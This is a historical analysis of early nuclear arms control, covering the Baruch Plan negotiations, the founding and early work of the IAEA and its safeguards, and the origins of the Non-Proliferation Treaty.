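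Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with a draft treaty that put disarmament first. Papers Past's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* records that states would outlaw the production and use of atomic weapons, destroy existing stocks within three months and pass laws within six months to punish violators. One new committee would organise the exchange of scientific information and another would oversee compliance, both under the Security Council and subject to its veto. At the end of July, Gromyko told a closed meeting that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, according to Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*. He said the Security Council could impose sanctions if necessary, but his terms would have let the Soviet Union veto any sanctions against itself.

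The dispute over whether controls or disarmament should come first was about who would be exposed if the process stopped halfway. On Baruch's schedule, the Soviet Union would open its territory while the United States went on making bombs. If the arrangement then broke down, Washington would keep its arsenal and also know where the Soviet mines and laboratories were. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, made this point during the talks. He argued that Moscow's only two cards were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game.

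Gromyko's schedule reversed the risk. The United States would destroy its bombs within months and rely on Soviet promises. It would have kept its trained staff, so it could probably have rearmed before the Soviet Union could arm. But American ground forces were going home, and Soviet troops appeared to threaten Europe. OSTI's *International Control*, a US government history, gives this as the reason Washington would not surrender the bomb without adequate controls.

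The Soviet position did shift a little. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway for the Wilson Center, describes the change using cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. In October a scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, warned Molotov that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose verification altogether. On 7 November Molotov proposed adding permanent international control, with special inspection bodies, to the Soviet terms, and Stalin approved two days later. But the inspection bodies would have belonged to the Security Council system, and Molotov still considered banning the weapons the most important task.

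The Commission adopted Baruch's terms at the end of December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Its chairman sent the report to the UN Security Council on 31 December. In a draft in the Wilson Center Digital Archive (1946), the Commission found that a ban could not protect law-abiding states by itself and had to be part of a wider control treaty. Gromyko was still asking for an early ban on the day of the vote, according to a news report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The Commission's vote had no effect because of the Soviet veto in the Council.

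### Terms, mistrust and bad faith

The plan's failure has three common explanations. One is that its terms were unacceptable to a state that did not yet have the bomb. There is good evidence for this. Inspectors might have supplied a target list for a preventive attack, and *Pravda* asked why the Americans could continue making bombs for most of the transition. Skobel'tsyn expected that any international authority would in reality be American, which was reasonable because Washington and its allies dominated the early United Nations.

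The harsh wording of Baruch's plan probably mattered less than the American lead in atomic weapons, since any schedule would have required one side to expose itself first. Stalin launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his terms. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given it up. Dropping Baruch's additions would only have restored the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, under which the United States also handed over its bombs last.

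Another explanation is that the two sides already deeply mistrusted each other. In February and March 1946, the American public learned of a Soviet atomic spy ring, the diplomat George Kennan sent Washington his "Long Telegram" arguing against cooperation with Moscow, the Soviet Union missed a deadline to withdraw its troops from Iran, and Churchill gave his "Iron Curtain" speech. The Acheson-Lilienthal report came out in the same weeks. Zaidi and Dafoe write that by mid-1946 the administration had given up hope of agreement and was negotiating for propaganda.

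This explains why the plan collapsed so quickly, but later Cold War events cannot explain why it failed. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, places the talks in the context of the Truman Doctrine, the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia and the Berlin blockade. These all came after the vote, so they can explain only why nobody revived the plan. Better relations during the war had not produced openness either. The Americans and British hid the bomb project from the Soviet Union while all three were fighting Germany, and American officials were uncovering Soviet atomic espionage from 1943.

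There is also evidence that both sides acted in bad faith. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, historians largely conclude that Baruch and his associates preferred no deal to a compromise, because they expected the United States to stay ahead for decades without a deal. Groves usually said that a Soviet bomb was twenty years away. He was confident partly because of a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium, and in December 1945 he claimed control of 97 per cent of world output. As a member of Acheson's committee, he signed a letter commending a plan to give all uranium to an international authority while he was trying to corner the supply.

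Holloway finds that Stalin and Molotov took great care over their position at the United Nations, but he does not infer from this that they thought an agreement was possible or even desirable. Stalin wanted to deny the Americans any political gain from their atomic monopoly while his scientists worked to end it, and a coherent counter-proposal served that purpose.

Not everyone acted in bad faith. The consultants believed that their plan could work, and Zaidi and Dafoe see every sign that they were sincere. Bad faith also explains little by itself, because it leaves open why the leaders had so little interest in a deal. Each side thought it would do better without one. Stalin would still have been building a bomb even if Baruch had been entirely sincere.

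Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning that it would have happened even without some of its causes. They add the inspection problem that Coe and Vaynman describe, in which any monitoring that could have reassured Washington would have looked to Moscow like a threat to its survival. They doubt that better-informed policymaking would have saved the plan. Success would have required a change as large as Stalin dying in the autumn of 1945, the Soviet Union accepting junior rank contentedly, or the two countries having equal conventional and nuclear forces.

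Zaidi and Dafoe also caution that this is a single case, in which one large shock might have changed the outcome, so they learn more from how officials reasoned than from the result. That caution is hard to reconcile with the word "overdetermined", which is a claim about what would have happened in other circumstances and cannot be checked against a second Baruch Plan. The verdict also depends heavily on what Stalin wanted, and they acknowledge that historians have written much less about the Soviet side than the American. Holloway's cables support their reading, but date from late 1946, more than a year into the crash programme, and can't show what Stalin would have accepted before it began.

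### An approach to Stalin before Hiroshima

Bohr wanted that earlier approach, and the timing gives his idea some support. In 1944 Stalin had committed fewer resources to his own bomb than he did after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which accelerated the Soviet project. No state yet had an arsenal to surrender, so the argument over who should disarm first would not have arisen in the same form. Telling Stalin about the project would also have revealed little, since Klaus Fuchs, a physicist working on it, was passing information to Moscow. Truman had another opportunity at the Potsdam conference in July 1945 but avoided telling Stalin clearly about the bomb.

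The same espionage weakens Bohr's case. If Stalin already knew, disclosure could only have been a gesture of goodwill, and he had a low opinion of such gestures. He regarded scientific exchange as a way of extracting American secrets. Soviet intelligence even approached Bohr. Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief, sent Stalin a report on the approach in 1945, and the Wilson Center's *Cold War International History Project Bulletin* (1994) published it. Stalin also opposed foreign missions on Soviet territory, and Bohr had no scheme that could have verified restraint without them.

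Western leaders were no readier. Churchill expected the bomb to keep the Soviet Union in check and to prolong British and American dominance. Henry Stimson, the US Secretary of War, spent much of 1945 considering what concessions to demand from Moscow in return for cooperation, including liberal Soviet reforms. By September he had dropped those demands and proposed that the Soviets not build a bomb in exchange for peaceful atomic technology and a promise that the West would not use its own bombs. Stalin had already ordered his crash programme.

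Approaching Moscow in 1944 would probably have removed a Soviet grievance without stopping the Soviet bomb. It was still worth trying, because it would have revealed so little. But Stalin would not have agreed to the treaty Bohr hoped for, and Churchill might not have either.

### Monopoly and timing

The year 1946 was about as early as founders could act, by two of the three meanings of "early". The technology had first been tested less than a year before, and it had not spread. Rivalry was hardening, but the two governments had been allies the previous summer. Advocates of acting before a capability spreads would expect these conditions to help.

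They helped less than expected because a monopoly gives the two sides opposite reasons to wait. American officials believed that their lead would last and that a treaty would give it up, while Soviet leaders expected to catch up and thought a treaty might make the American lead permanent. Young's veil of uncertainty was also absent, since everyone knew that the United States would give up an arsenal and the Soviet Union would give up the chance to build one.

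The Americans overestimated how long their nuclear monopoly would last. In September 1944 Bush and his colleague James Conant had advised that other countries could catch up within four years, but longer estimates were more widely accepted. Officials pointed to the ruined Soviet economy, although Zaidi and Dafoe cite a calculation that its output in 1946 was about 14 times the cost of the whole Manhattan Project. The Soviet test of August 1949 surprised most American intelligence and military planners. If they had expected it so soon, they would have had more reason to trade away the monopoly while it still had value, but Stalin would have had even less reason to make concessions in return.

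In their last report, in May 1948, the Commission's members admitted that they had reached a stalemate. When the United States proposed suspending the Commission's work, the Ukrainian delegate told the UN Security Council that the aim was to wreck the General Assembly's resolutions on eliminating atomic weapons. Soviet diplomats' draft instructions of November 1948 dismissed a proposed quota on atomic production as useless without a ban on the weapons. The Soviet test ended the American monopoly but did not revive the talks, which stopped three months later, in November 1949. The General Assembly dissolved the Commission in January 1952.

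The first Soviet test ended the American monopoly on atomic bombs but did not make the two sides equal. The world's stock had grown from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949, and nearly all of them were American. The loss of the monopoly was not enough to produce a deal, but we cannot tell from this case whether equality would have been.

The failure also discouraged people who had believed in international control. In 1947 Oppenheimer asked Baruch's successor to have the United States withdraw from the negotiations. Eisenhower's 1953 proposal for a smaller atomic agency did not require either side to give up its bombs.

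## The International Atomic Energy Agency, 1953–1968

President Eisenhower addressed the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953, nine months after Stalin died and less than five months after the armistice in Korea. He proposed that governments with nuclear programmes hand over some of their uranium and fissile material (the enriched uranium and plutonium that bombs need) to a new international agency. The agency would guard this material and distribute it for use in medicine, farming and electricity generation. His programme, soon known as Atoms for Peace, avoided the demand for worldwide inspection that had helped to defeat the Baruch Plan. He said governments could begin "without the irritations and mutual suspicions" that came with any attempt at such inspection.

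### An offer that Moscow refused

Eisenhower still hoped to shrink the arsenals, but slowly and indirectly. Fischer (1997), in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, describes the plan as a bank whose deposits would draw down both sides' stocks until neither could destroy the other in a surprise attack. Fischer helped to negotiate the agency's statute and then worked there for 24 years, so he knew the talks first-hand but was hardly a neutral judge of their result.

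Equal deposits would have taken a much larger share of the Soviet arsenal than of the American one. Fischer puts the American arsenal at 1,200 warheads in 1952 and the Soviet one at 50. If each government had deposited the material for 40 warheads, the United States would have lost about 3 per cent of its arsenal and the Soviet Union 80 per cent, which no Soviet leader was likely to accept.

The Soviet government replied that both sides should first renounce nuclear weapons, much as Gromyko had argued in 1946. Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, also pointed out that power reactors make plutonium, so a programme to build them around the world would spread the material for bombs. Gerard Smith, who advised John Foster Dulles on atomic matters, later recalled telling him that Molotov understood the problem better than Dulles did. When Soviet officials asked how the United States would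 prevent the spread, the Americans answered only that "ways could be found".

On 1 May 1954 Washington told Moscow that it would create the agency with or without Soviet participation. An agency without the Soviet Union required a different design, because the Americans saw no reason to lock up their material if the Soviet Union kept all of its own. In November the American ambassador to the UN, Henry Cabot Lodge, suggested that the agency could act as a clearing house, passing requests for material to the states that had it. Early in 1955 the United States began drafting a statute in Washington with Britain, France, Canada, Australia, South Africa, Belgium and Portugal. The last four were included because of their uranium, as was Canada in part. The eight planned to found the agency themselves and invite other states afterwards.

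### Why Moscow changed its mind

On 18 July 1955 the Soviet government agreed to join the talks. The same day, the American, Soviet, British and French leaders opened their summit in Geneva, the first such meeting since Potsdam in 1945. Moscow also promised the agency 50 kilograms of uranium-235 and offered to take part in a study of safeguards. In August Soviet scientists attended a UN conference in Geneva on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, where they met Western colleagues outside the Soviet Union for the first time since the war.

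Fischer thinks Stalin would never have agreed to any of this in his last years. The sequence fits Jervis's view that rivals establish regimes once they fear unregulated competition, and Vaynman's view that a change of leadership can make agreement possible. But Stalin had been dead for more than two years by July 1955, and his successors had refused for much of that time, so the thaw made agreement possible but did not make it attractive to them.

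The Soviet Union now had more to lose by staying out than it did when Eisenhower gave his speech. In 1946 Moscow could block any scheme for controlling the bomb by refusing to join, because none made sense without it, but a clearing house for civil reactors could work without Soviet participation. If the Soviet Union stayed away, eight states friendly to Washington would write the rules for a new industry and appear as the sponsors of progress in Asia and Africa. The Soviet Union had opened a small nuclear power station in 1954 and had its own technology to offer. Its leaders wanted political influence and scientific contacts, and they did not want the United States to dominate the field. The Americans had redesigned the agency so that it no longer depended on the Soviet Union, which created the risk of exclusion that Fearon describes.

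The United States had its own reasons to go ahead. Secrecy had not stopped the Soviet Union or Britain from building the bomb, and in 1954 Congress loosened the secrecy laws so that American firms and officials could share civil technology. Senator John Pastore said that if the Soviet Union led in bringing atomic power to countries short of energy, "we shall have lost the battle". The American and Soviet governments both expected to win friends by giving reactors to other countries.

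The superpowers could also agree because membership required so little of them. According to Fischer, joining legally obliged a state only to pay its share of the budget. Safeguards would apply to states that received help through the agency, or to plants and fuel that governments asked it to inspect. Neither superpower needed the help, and the exposure problem that Coe and Vaynman describe did not arise because no inspector would enter an American or Soviet weapons plant. By 1960 the United States had 18,700 warheads and the Soviet Union had 1,700.

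The pledges of material showed how little was left of the original plan. The United States promised 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, the Soviet Union 50 and Britain 20. The Soviet contribution would have been enough for perhaps two weapons, even if enriched to bomb grade.

### Uranium sellers, reactor buyers and India

In February 1956 the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Brazil and India joined the original eight, and the twelve produced a nearly final statute in eight weeks. Röhrlich's *The Cold War, the developing world* (2016), based on American, British, South African, UN and agency archives, finds that American-Soviet understanding in the talks was "at times strikingly good". The harder arguments were often between states that produced uranium and those that expected to receive the agency's help. Many developing countries feared discrimination or "atomic colonialism" by the agency. The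 Wilson Center's *The Cold War, the developing world, and the creation of the IAEA* describes the agency as the first major international organisation whose formation developing countries considerably influenced.

One argument was over who would run the agency. The Board of Governors would approve safeguards agreements, appoint inspectors and decide whether a state had cheated, while the annual conference of all members would have much less power. The eight-nation draft reserved five of the board's sixteen seats for uranium producers. India proposed a formula that divided the world into eight regions. The five countries most advanced in nuclear technology would hold seats as long as they kept that rank, and so would the most advanced country in each region without one of those five. This gave seats to the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada, and to India, Brazil, South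 Africa, Australia and Japan as the leading countries in their regions. The formula has outlasted the Cold War, although the board has grown from 23 members to 35.

India also led the opposition to safeguards. The United States had proposed detailed inspection rules, taken from the agreements it was already signing with individual countries. The rules allowed inspectors access "at all times" to all relevant places, data and people, and let the agency require a state to deposit any plutonium that its reactors did not need. Homi Bhabha, the physicist who headed India's atomic programme, objected that the deposit rule would put countries that accepted aid under the control of "23 gentlemen in Vienna".

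Two of his other objections were harder to dismiss. Safeguards on natural uranium would burden countries that had to import it, while those with their own mines escaped. And if safeguards followed the material through each generation, from uranium to plutonium to the next reactor's fuel, a country that accepted help once might never be free of inspection. India had a practical interest in the uranium rule, since it planned to run a Canadian-supplied research reactor, CIRUS, on natural uranium. But the complaint about fairness was sound, because the states with bombs and mature industries were writing rules that would mainly apply to others. The University of Vienna's *The IAEA's Early History* records the fear that safeguards would divide the world into atomic "haves" and "have-nots".

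The disputes did not divide countries along Cold War lines. France, an American ally, sided with India on natural uranium, which Fischer attributes to French resentment of American efforts to keep France from getting the bomb. The Soviet Union gave India some support and tried to hold down the agency's budget. It also won a clause referring questions of international security to the UN Security Council, where it had the veto that Baruch had tried to avoid. The United States, with British and Canadian support, kept most of its inspection rules, but India secured wording that limited the agency's rights to what was relevant to each project.

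Eighty-two states met at UN headquarters in New York on 20 September 1956 to settle the text of the agency's statute. Apart from safeguards, the main dispute was over whether Beijing or Taipei should represent China, and the Soviet Union lost it. The French and Swiss delegations found a compromise on surplus plutonium. Thailand, apparently at American prompting, proposed the most consequential amendment, which attracted little attention. It allowed a state to ask the agency to apply safeguards to any of its own nuclear activities, even those unconnected to agency aid. Some delegates thought this naive because they believed no sensible government would volunteer. The committee that tidied the text late one night did not specify who would pay for such inspections.

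### Hungary, Suez and the luck of the calendar

The conference approved the statute on 23 October 1956. Demonstrations in Budapest turned into an uprising the same day. The statute opened for signature on 26 October. Israel invaded Egypt three days later, and Britain and France soon joined the attack to regain control of the Suez Canal. In early November Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian revolt.

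A conference planned for a month later would have met in a much worse atmosphere. This may have been a window in the strict sense, an agreement that the rivals would have refused soon afterwards, but what happened next weakens the case. After the crises in Hungary and Suez, both superpowers could still have declined to ratify the statute, yet both ratified it, and it entered into force on 29 July 1957. They evidently still wanted the agency, though ratifying a finished text is easier than bargaining over a draft. Bernhard Bechhoefer, an American negotiator, thought the most significant feature of the talks "was that they succeeded", as the University of Vienna's *The Creation of the IAEA* records.

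The Suez crisis damaged the agency's purpose more than its founding. Humiliation at Suez persuaded the French prime minister, Guy Mollet, to press on with a French bomb. According to Fischer, France decided in the same weeks to supply Israel with a reactor at Dimona and the technology to separate plutonium. The crisis also convinced Western Europe that it needed an alternative to Middle Eastern oil, and the resulting enthusiasm for nuclear power led to a rival inspectorate.

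### An agency with little to do

In *Looking back*, an essay for the agency's thirtieth anniversary, Fischer writes that Eisenhower had four main tasks in mind for it, and that none was in early prospect by 1957. A few years later, the agency's actual work was still far from the plan.

| Task | What the founders expected | The position by the early 1960s |
|---|---|---|
| Holding fissile material | Governments would deposit part of their stocks | Almost none of the promised material reached Vienna, and the agency never built a store |
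| Supplying reactors and fuel | Members would obtain them through the agency | Buyers dealt directly with the suppliers |
| Inspecting civil plants | Safeguards would follow the agency's supplies | Inspectors made their first visit in 1962, to a very small research reactor in Norway |
| Technical assistance | The statute did not name it as a separate function | It was the most rapidly growing programme, worth about $2.3 million in 1961 |

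The United States did much to cause this. By the end of 1959 it had signed nuclear cooperation agreements with 42 countries. Direct deals were quicker for the buyer and let Congress choose who received American material, whereas the agency would have had to consider requests from communist members too. The Soviet Union had similar agreements with 26 countries by 1968. It sent no inspectors, but it made recipients return their used fuel, which contained the plutonium.

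The agency suffered a more serious setback in 1958, when the United States agreed to supply the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) with reactors and fuel and to let Euratom inspect its own members. France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg had founded Euratom to develop nuclear power together. Sterling Cole, a former American congressman who had become the agency's first director general, protested to Eisenhower by telegram. Robert McKinney, the American on the agency's board, warned the State Department that without a compromise "we might just as well consider the IAEA finished".

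Eisenhower and the State Department put European unity first because they wanted to bind West Germany to its neighbours. Euratom also had working safeguards already, while the agency had none. The decision to rely on Euratom's safeguards kept the agency's inspectors out of most of Western Europe until 1978. It also removed the main benefit that agency safeguards could have offered Moscow, which was information about the nuclear industry of West Germany, the state it distrusted most. Fischer argues that this left the Soviet Union no reason to help build the system and good reason to side with India against it.

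The good relations of the negotiations did not last once the agency began its daily work. The Soviet Union had expected a director general from a neutral country and resented Cole's appointment. The UN official Ralph Bunche remarked that the Cold War raged more violently on the agency's board than in the UN. The board held 25 meetings on whether to hire the first staff for a safeguards division. When experts discussed a ban on nuclear tests in 1958, the agency seemed a natural choice to monitor it, but Western governments insisted that the agency deal only with peaceful activities.

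The rivals who had agreed easily on the statute fought over almost every step in carrying it out. The statute had postponed the difficult question of how much inspection states would accept. Postponing such questions is a common way to reach early agreement, and it meant that observers could tell little from the 1956 signatures about how strong the agency would be.

### The first rules for inspectors

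Canada and Japan broke the deadlock on safeguards. Canada supplied three tons of natural uranium for a Japanese research reactor, and the two governments asked the agency to apply safeguards. In January 1959 the board approved arrangements for this one case by 16 votes to 2, with 4 abstentions. Negotiating each case separately would have taken far too long, so the staff drafted general rules. India and the Soviet Union opposed them, but the board adopted the first set on 31 January 1961.

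These rules covered only reactors producing less than 100 megawatts of heat, mostly research reactors. A second document, approved that June, governed the inspectors. A state could refuse any individual inspector. Except after an incident, it would receive at least a week's notice of a visit, with the inspector's name and time of arrival. It could also choose the inspector's route into the country and send officials to accompany him.

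Many governments worried that foreign inspectors would steal industrial or military secrets, even from purely civil plants. A week's notice gave a government time to tidy its records or move small quantities of material, though not to hide a reactor. The rules also applied only to the plant or fuel named in an agreement. In 1962 and 1963 South Africa and Israel notified the agency of deliveries of ten tonnes of uranium oxide to Israel. Neither this uranium nor Israel's reactor at Dimona was under safeguards, and the agency had only a promise of peaceful use.

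Soviet hostility peaked in 1961. Soviet representatives were calling safeguards a spider's web that capitalists had spun to hold back developing countries. When the conference elected Sigvard Eklund, a Swedish scientist whom the West favoured, as the next director general, the Soviet delegate Vassily Emelyanov walked out and declared he would never speak to Eklund or answer his letters.

### The Soviet turn of 1963

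In June 1963 Emelyanov astonished the board by saying that the Soviet Union had always considered safeguards the agency's most important task. The Soviet Union voted to extend the rules to reactors of any size and called for a general review of the system. The members' conference endorsed the extension by 57 votes to 4.

The French governor Bertrand Goldschmidt attributed the change to better relations after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which also made the Limited Test Ban Treaty possible. Another possible explanation is the Soviet experience with China. Soviet engineers had helped China towards a bomb before the two governments quarrelled, and Nikita Khrushchev later claimed that a prototype had been packed for shipment when Moscow cancelled the delivery. Fischer accepts that both experiences may have contributed, but has "no doubt" that the underlying cause was concern about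 West Germany's emerging nuclear programme.

Fear of a West German bomb explains why Moscow wanted safeguards better than it explains the timing. Soviet leaders had the same fear in 1958, and Euratom was still keeping the agency's inspectors out in 1963. The missile crisis accounts for the timing, because it showed both governments how dangerous their rivalry was. By then France had also tested a bomb, and other countries seemed likely to follow. Once Washington and Moscow shared an interest in stopping other countries from getting the bomb, an agency that inspected those countries became useful to both. This fits Boudreaux and colleagues' view that such cooperation had to wait until each superpower could destroy the other.

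The board then moved quickly. In 1965 it adopted a clearer system for reactors of all sizes, known by its document number, INFCIRC/66. It added rules for plants that reprocess used fuel in 1966 and for factories that make fuel in 1968. Meanwhile, the United States began to insist that the agency's inspectors replace its own under new or amended agreements, except those with Euratom. Every partner except Japan objected at first, because they knew the American inspectors and feared that the agency might send nationals of an unfriendly state. They gave way because they needed American fuel. A Toynbee Prize Foundation review (2024) of Röhrlich's later book on the agency notes that by the 1960s the leading members talked about safeguards as much as about assistance, and that the staff had to cajole states into agreements.

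In June 1964 the agency's safeguards agreements covered 36 reactors in 11 states. Six years later the approved agreements covered 32 states and 82 plants, including 68 research reactors and only 10 plants that generated power. The safeguards budget rose from $354,000 in 1965 to about $1.3 million in 1970, still a small sum for a worldwide inspectorate.

The agency also learned how hard it was to account for nuclear material. In August and September 1967, ten inspectors followed ten tons of used reactor fuel through a reprocessing plant at West Valley in New York State. They accounted for all but 0.3 per cent of the nuclear material. That was a good result for a first attempt, but at a plant separating a tonne of plutonium a year, the same fraction would be 3 kilograms, close to the amount in a bomb.

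### Did Atoms for Peace help to spread the bomb?

Many people have agreed with Molotov's 1954 objection. In 1966 the British writer Leonard Beaton said that only a social psychologist could hope to explain why the owners of such terrible weapons had tried to spread the industry needed to make them. American officials had seen the difficulty ten years earlier. The Atomic Energy Commission's official history describes promotion and control as contradictory aims, because success in one tended to hurt the other. The commission's staff considered adding radioactive tracers to nuclear material so that inspectors could follow it, but found this impractical. They also calculated that a moderately sized chemical plant would need 40 full-time inspectors.

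Some of what the programme released was clearly useful for weapons. At the Geneva conference of 1955, France published its closely guarded method for separating plutonium from used fuel. The United States supplied South Africa with research reactor fuel enriched to 90 per cent, which is bomb grade. The agency itself provided more encouragement than material. According to *Turf Wars and Green Revolutions*, a history of its work in developing countries, the agency's apparently non-political status obscured its role in propaganda and gave authority to exaggerated hopes for atomic energy. Creager and Rentetzi's *Sharing the “safe” atom* similarly treats the agency's radiation safety standards and technical aid as part of Cold War politics. The Wilson Center's *Inspectors for Peace* calls the agency's mission paradoxical, since sharing nuclear knowledge risks producing the new weapon states that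 inspectors are meant to prevent.

The official reply starts with what would have happened without the policy. John Hall, who ran the Atomic Energy Commission's international division, argued in the mid-1950s that the United States should not withdraw from the policy, because other suppliers would fill the gap and care less about diversion. Fischer adds that governments could slow the spread of nuclear technology but not stop it, and that only the United States was then willing to attach controls. He argues that in the long run states decided for or against the bomb based on their security, regardless of what they could buy.

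Events up to 1968 mostly support the reply. France and China, the two states that became nuclear powers between 1957 and 1968, did not depend on the agency's programmes. France built its own industry, and China received weapons help directly from the Soviet Union. Israel obtained its reactor from France. But these examples do not show the slower effects of training and research reactors, which might take twenty years to appear. India is the best evidence for the critics. It made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear explosion in CIRUS, a reactor that Canada had supplied under a pledge of peaceful use and that used American heavy water.

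Political scientists have since tested the charge statistically. Matthew Fuhrmann, in *Spreading Temptation* (2009), examined civil nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 and found that recipients of such help were more likely to start weapons programmes, particularly if they also faced military threats. Nicholas Miller, in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), found that states with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. He accepts that these programmes increase technical capacity, but argues that they also make a secret weapons effort easier to detect and give a government more to lose if foreign suppliers cut it off.

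Fuhrmann counts agreements to provide many kinds of nuclear help, while Miller counts power programmes. In the 1950s the United States mostly gave away research reactors and training, so Fuhrmann's measure is closer to Atoms for Peace. It is also more open to the objection that governments already interested in a bomb may have sought out civil agreements. On balance, Atoms for Peace probably made weapons easier to build for a few determined states. The bilateral deals were mainly responsible for this, and without the agency they would still have gone ahead, perhaps with weaker controls.

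### Whether an early start paid off

Supporters of early founding can argue that even a weak agency was worth having, because it was ready when the superpowers wanted a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Thailand's clause is good evidence of lock-in. Delegates had considered it pointless, but it became a legal basis for inspecting all of a state's nuclear material under the 1968 treaty. Fischer concedes that an older clause on agreements between states might have served instead, but he doubts that its drafters intended anything so broad. By 1968 the agency also had inspectors, a board on which both superpowers sat, and rules for most of the important plants.

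The first general inspection rules came more than seven years after Eisenhower's speech, and completing them took another seven. Founders who began in 1968 would have needed at least some of that time. They might have moved faster, because the superpowers' quarrels, which caused the worst delays, had eased by then. But they would also have had to bargain over who should sit on the board with many newly independent states taking part. The early start therefore probably saved a few years when governments expected several more countries to build the bomb.

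But the agency stayed weak for its first six years, and its own sponsor weakened it further. It grew after Moscow changed its policy for reasons largely unrelated to anything the agency had achieved. If the Soviet Union had kept its 1961 position, the agency would probably have remained a modest technical aid office with a few reactors to inspect. Even in 1968, its inspectors could visit only the plants and fuel named in an agreement, and a government could build another reactor nearby without telling them.

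## The Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1958 to the present

In October 1958, when three states had the bomb, the Irish foreign minister, Frank Aiken, asked the UN General Assembly to recognise that the spread of nuclear weapons was dangerous. He withdrew the proposal after 44 of the 81 members abstained on its main paragraph. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature ten years later, and almost every state has since joined. The treaty also changed the IAEA's work by requiring states that joined without nuclear weapons to open all their civil nuclear material to inspectors.

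### From resolution to treaty

Aiken submitted a new draft each autumn. In 1959 the Soviet bloc abstained because the text would have let the United States keep weapons on allied soil as long as American forces controlled them. In 1960 the Soviet Union voted in favour and the United States abstained, because that year's draft asked states to stop spreading or acquiring nuclear weapons at once, without any inspection. The 1961 draft passed unanimously. It called for a treaty under which nuclear states would not give other states control of their weapons or the information needed to make them, and the other states would not make or acquire any.

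Both superpowers could vote for this because nobody had defined "control". The United States already had nuclear weapons in West Germany and several other allied countries, and it was planning a NATO nuclear fleet called the Multilateral Force. By 1963, American officials favoured a version in which surface ships with crews from several countries would carry 200 missiles. There would be 25 ships, and Washington would keep a veto over firing the missiles. The Americans thought the fleet could help stop proliferation, since a share in it might satisfy West Germany and keep it from building its own bomb. The Soviet government considered the fleet a form of proliferation because it would put German officers next to nuclear missiles.

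Nuclear tests by France and China made it more urgent to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The French test of February 1960 showed that an American guarantee did not always satisfy an ally. China's programme worried Kennedy, and in July 1963 he told Averell Harriman, his negotiator in Moscow, to find out whether Khrushchev would help limit it or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest, and China tested a bomb in October 1964. President Johnson then appointed a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy secretary of defence. In January 1965 it urged a much greater effort against proliferation, including a treaty.

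In December 1964 Johnson had stopped pressing the allies to accept the fleet, but he hadn't ruled it out. The American draft treaty of August 1965 therefore left room for a collective force, as long as it did not create an additional independent power to use nuclear weapons. The Soviet draft of September barred any transfer of nuclear weapons, even through a group of states. The negotiators made little progress until the autumn of 1966, when Dean Rusk, the American Secretary of State, and Andrei Gromyko, by then the Soviet foreign minister, agreed on a ban on transferring nuclear weapons or control over them "to any recipient whatsoever".

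That wording ended the plan for a jointly owned fleet but did not mention the American weapons already in Europe. In 1967 American officials told their allies in writing that stationing weapons abroad was lawful. The United States would hand nothing over unless it decided to go to war, they argued, and at that point the treaty would no longer apply. They showed this interpretation to Soviet diplomats, who did not object. Each government gave up little, since Washington dropped a fleet that few allies wanted and Moscow stopped contesting an arrangement it could not have ended.

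On 24 August 1967 the American and Soviet delegations submitted separate but identical drafts to the disarmament committee in Geneva. Article III, on inspections, was blank. The Soviet Union wanted IAEA inspectors in every non-nuclear state, but Euratom's members wanted to go on inspecting themselves. As a compromise, the drafts of January 1968 let states conclude safeguards agreements with the agency "either individually or together with other States", so Euratom could negotiate for its members and keep its inspectors alongside the agency's.

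The delay after 1958 probably did less harm than it might appear. France and China acquired the bomb in those years and Israel built the Dimona reactor, but all three had strong reasons to refuse a treaty, and France and China did not join the NPT until 1992. A 1958 treaty would also have lacked inspections, because the IAEA did not adopt its first general rules for them until 1961.

### What each superpower wanted stopped

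Moscow feared a West German bomb most, and by the mid-1960s it also had a hostile nuclear neighbour in China. American officials also worried about West Germany, as well as Japan, India, Israel and Sweden. Every new nuclear state would have reduced the advantage that nuclear weapons gave the superpowers and given another government the means to draw them into a nuclear war.

The superpowers' shared dislike of proliferation does not explain why they needed each other's help. Coe and Vaynman's earlier article, *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), addresses this by treating the treaty as collusion between the two. In their account, the most important deal was between Washington and Moscow, each of which would keep the states in its own sphere from getting the bomb as long as the other did the same.

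Some invented numbers illustrate why neither patron would do enough alone. Suppose a patron loses 4 by restraining its ally, in security guarantees, aid and goodwill. The ally's bomb would harm the patron by 3 and the rival by 6. A patron thinking only of itself leaves its ally alone, because 4 is more than 3. If both patrons do this, each loses 9, with 3 from its own ally's bomb and 6 from the other's. If both restrain their allies, each loses only 4. But a patron does best, losing 3, if it leaves its own ally alone while its rival restrains the other. A deal to restrain both allies therefore lasts only if each side can see that the other is keeping it, and IAEA inspectors in West Germany or Poland could provide that information.

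West German leaders saw the treaty in much the same way. In February 1967 Chancellor Kurt Georg Kiesinger complained of "atomic complicity" between the superpowers. Later American conduct also fits this view. Under American pressure, South Korea cancelled its purchase of a French reprocessing plant in 1976, and Taiwan shut down a research reactor in 1988. The Soviet Union brought its East European allies into the treaty, and it generally took back the used fuel from reactors it had supplied.

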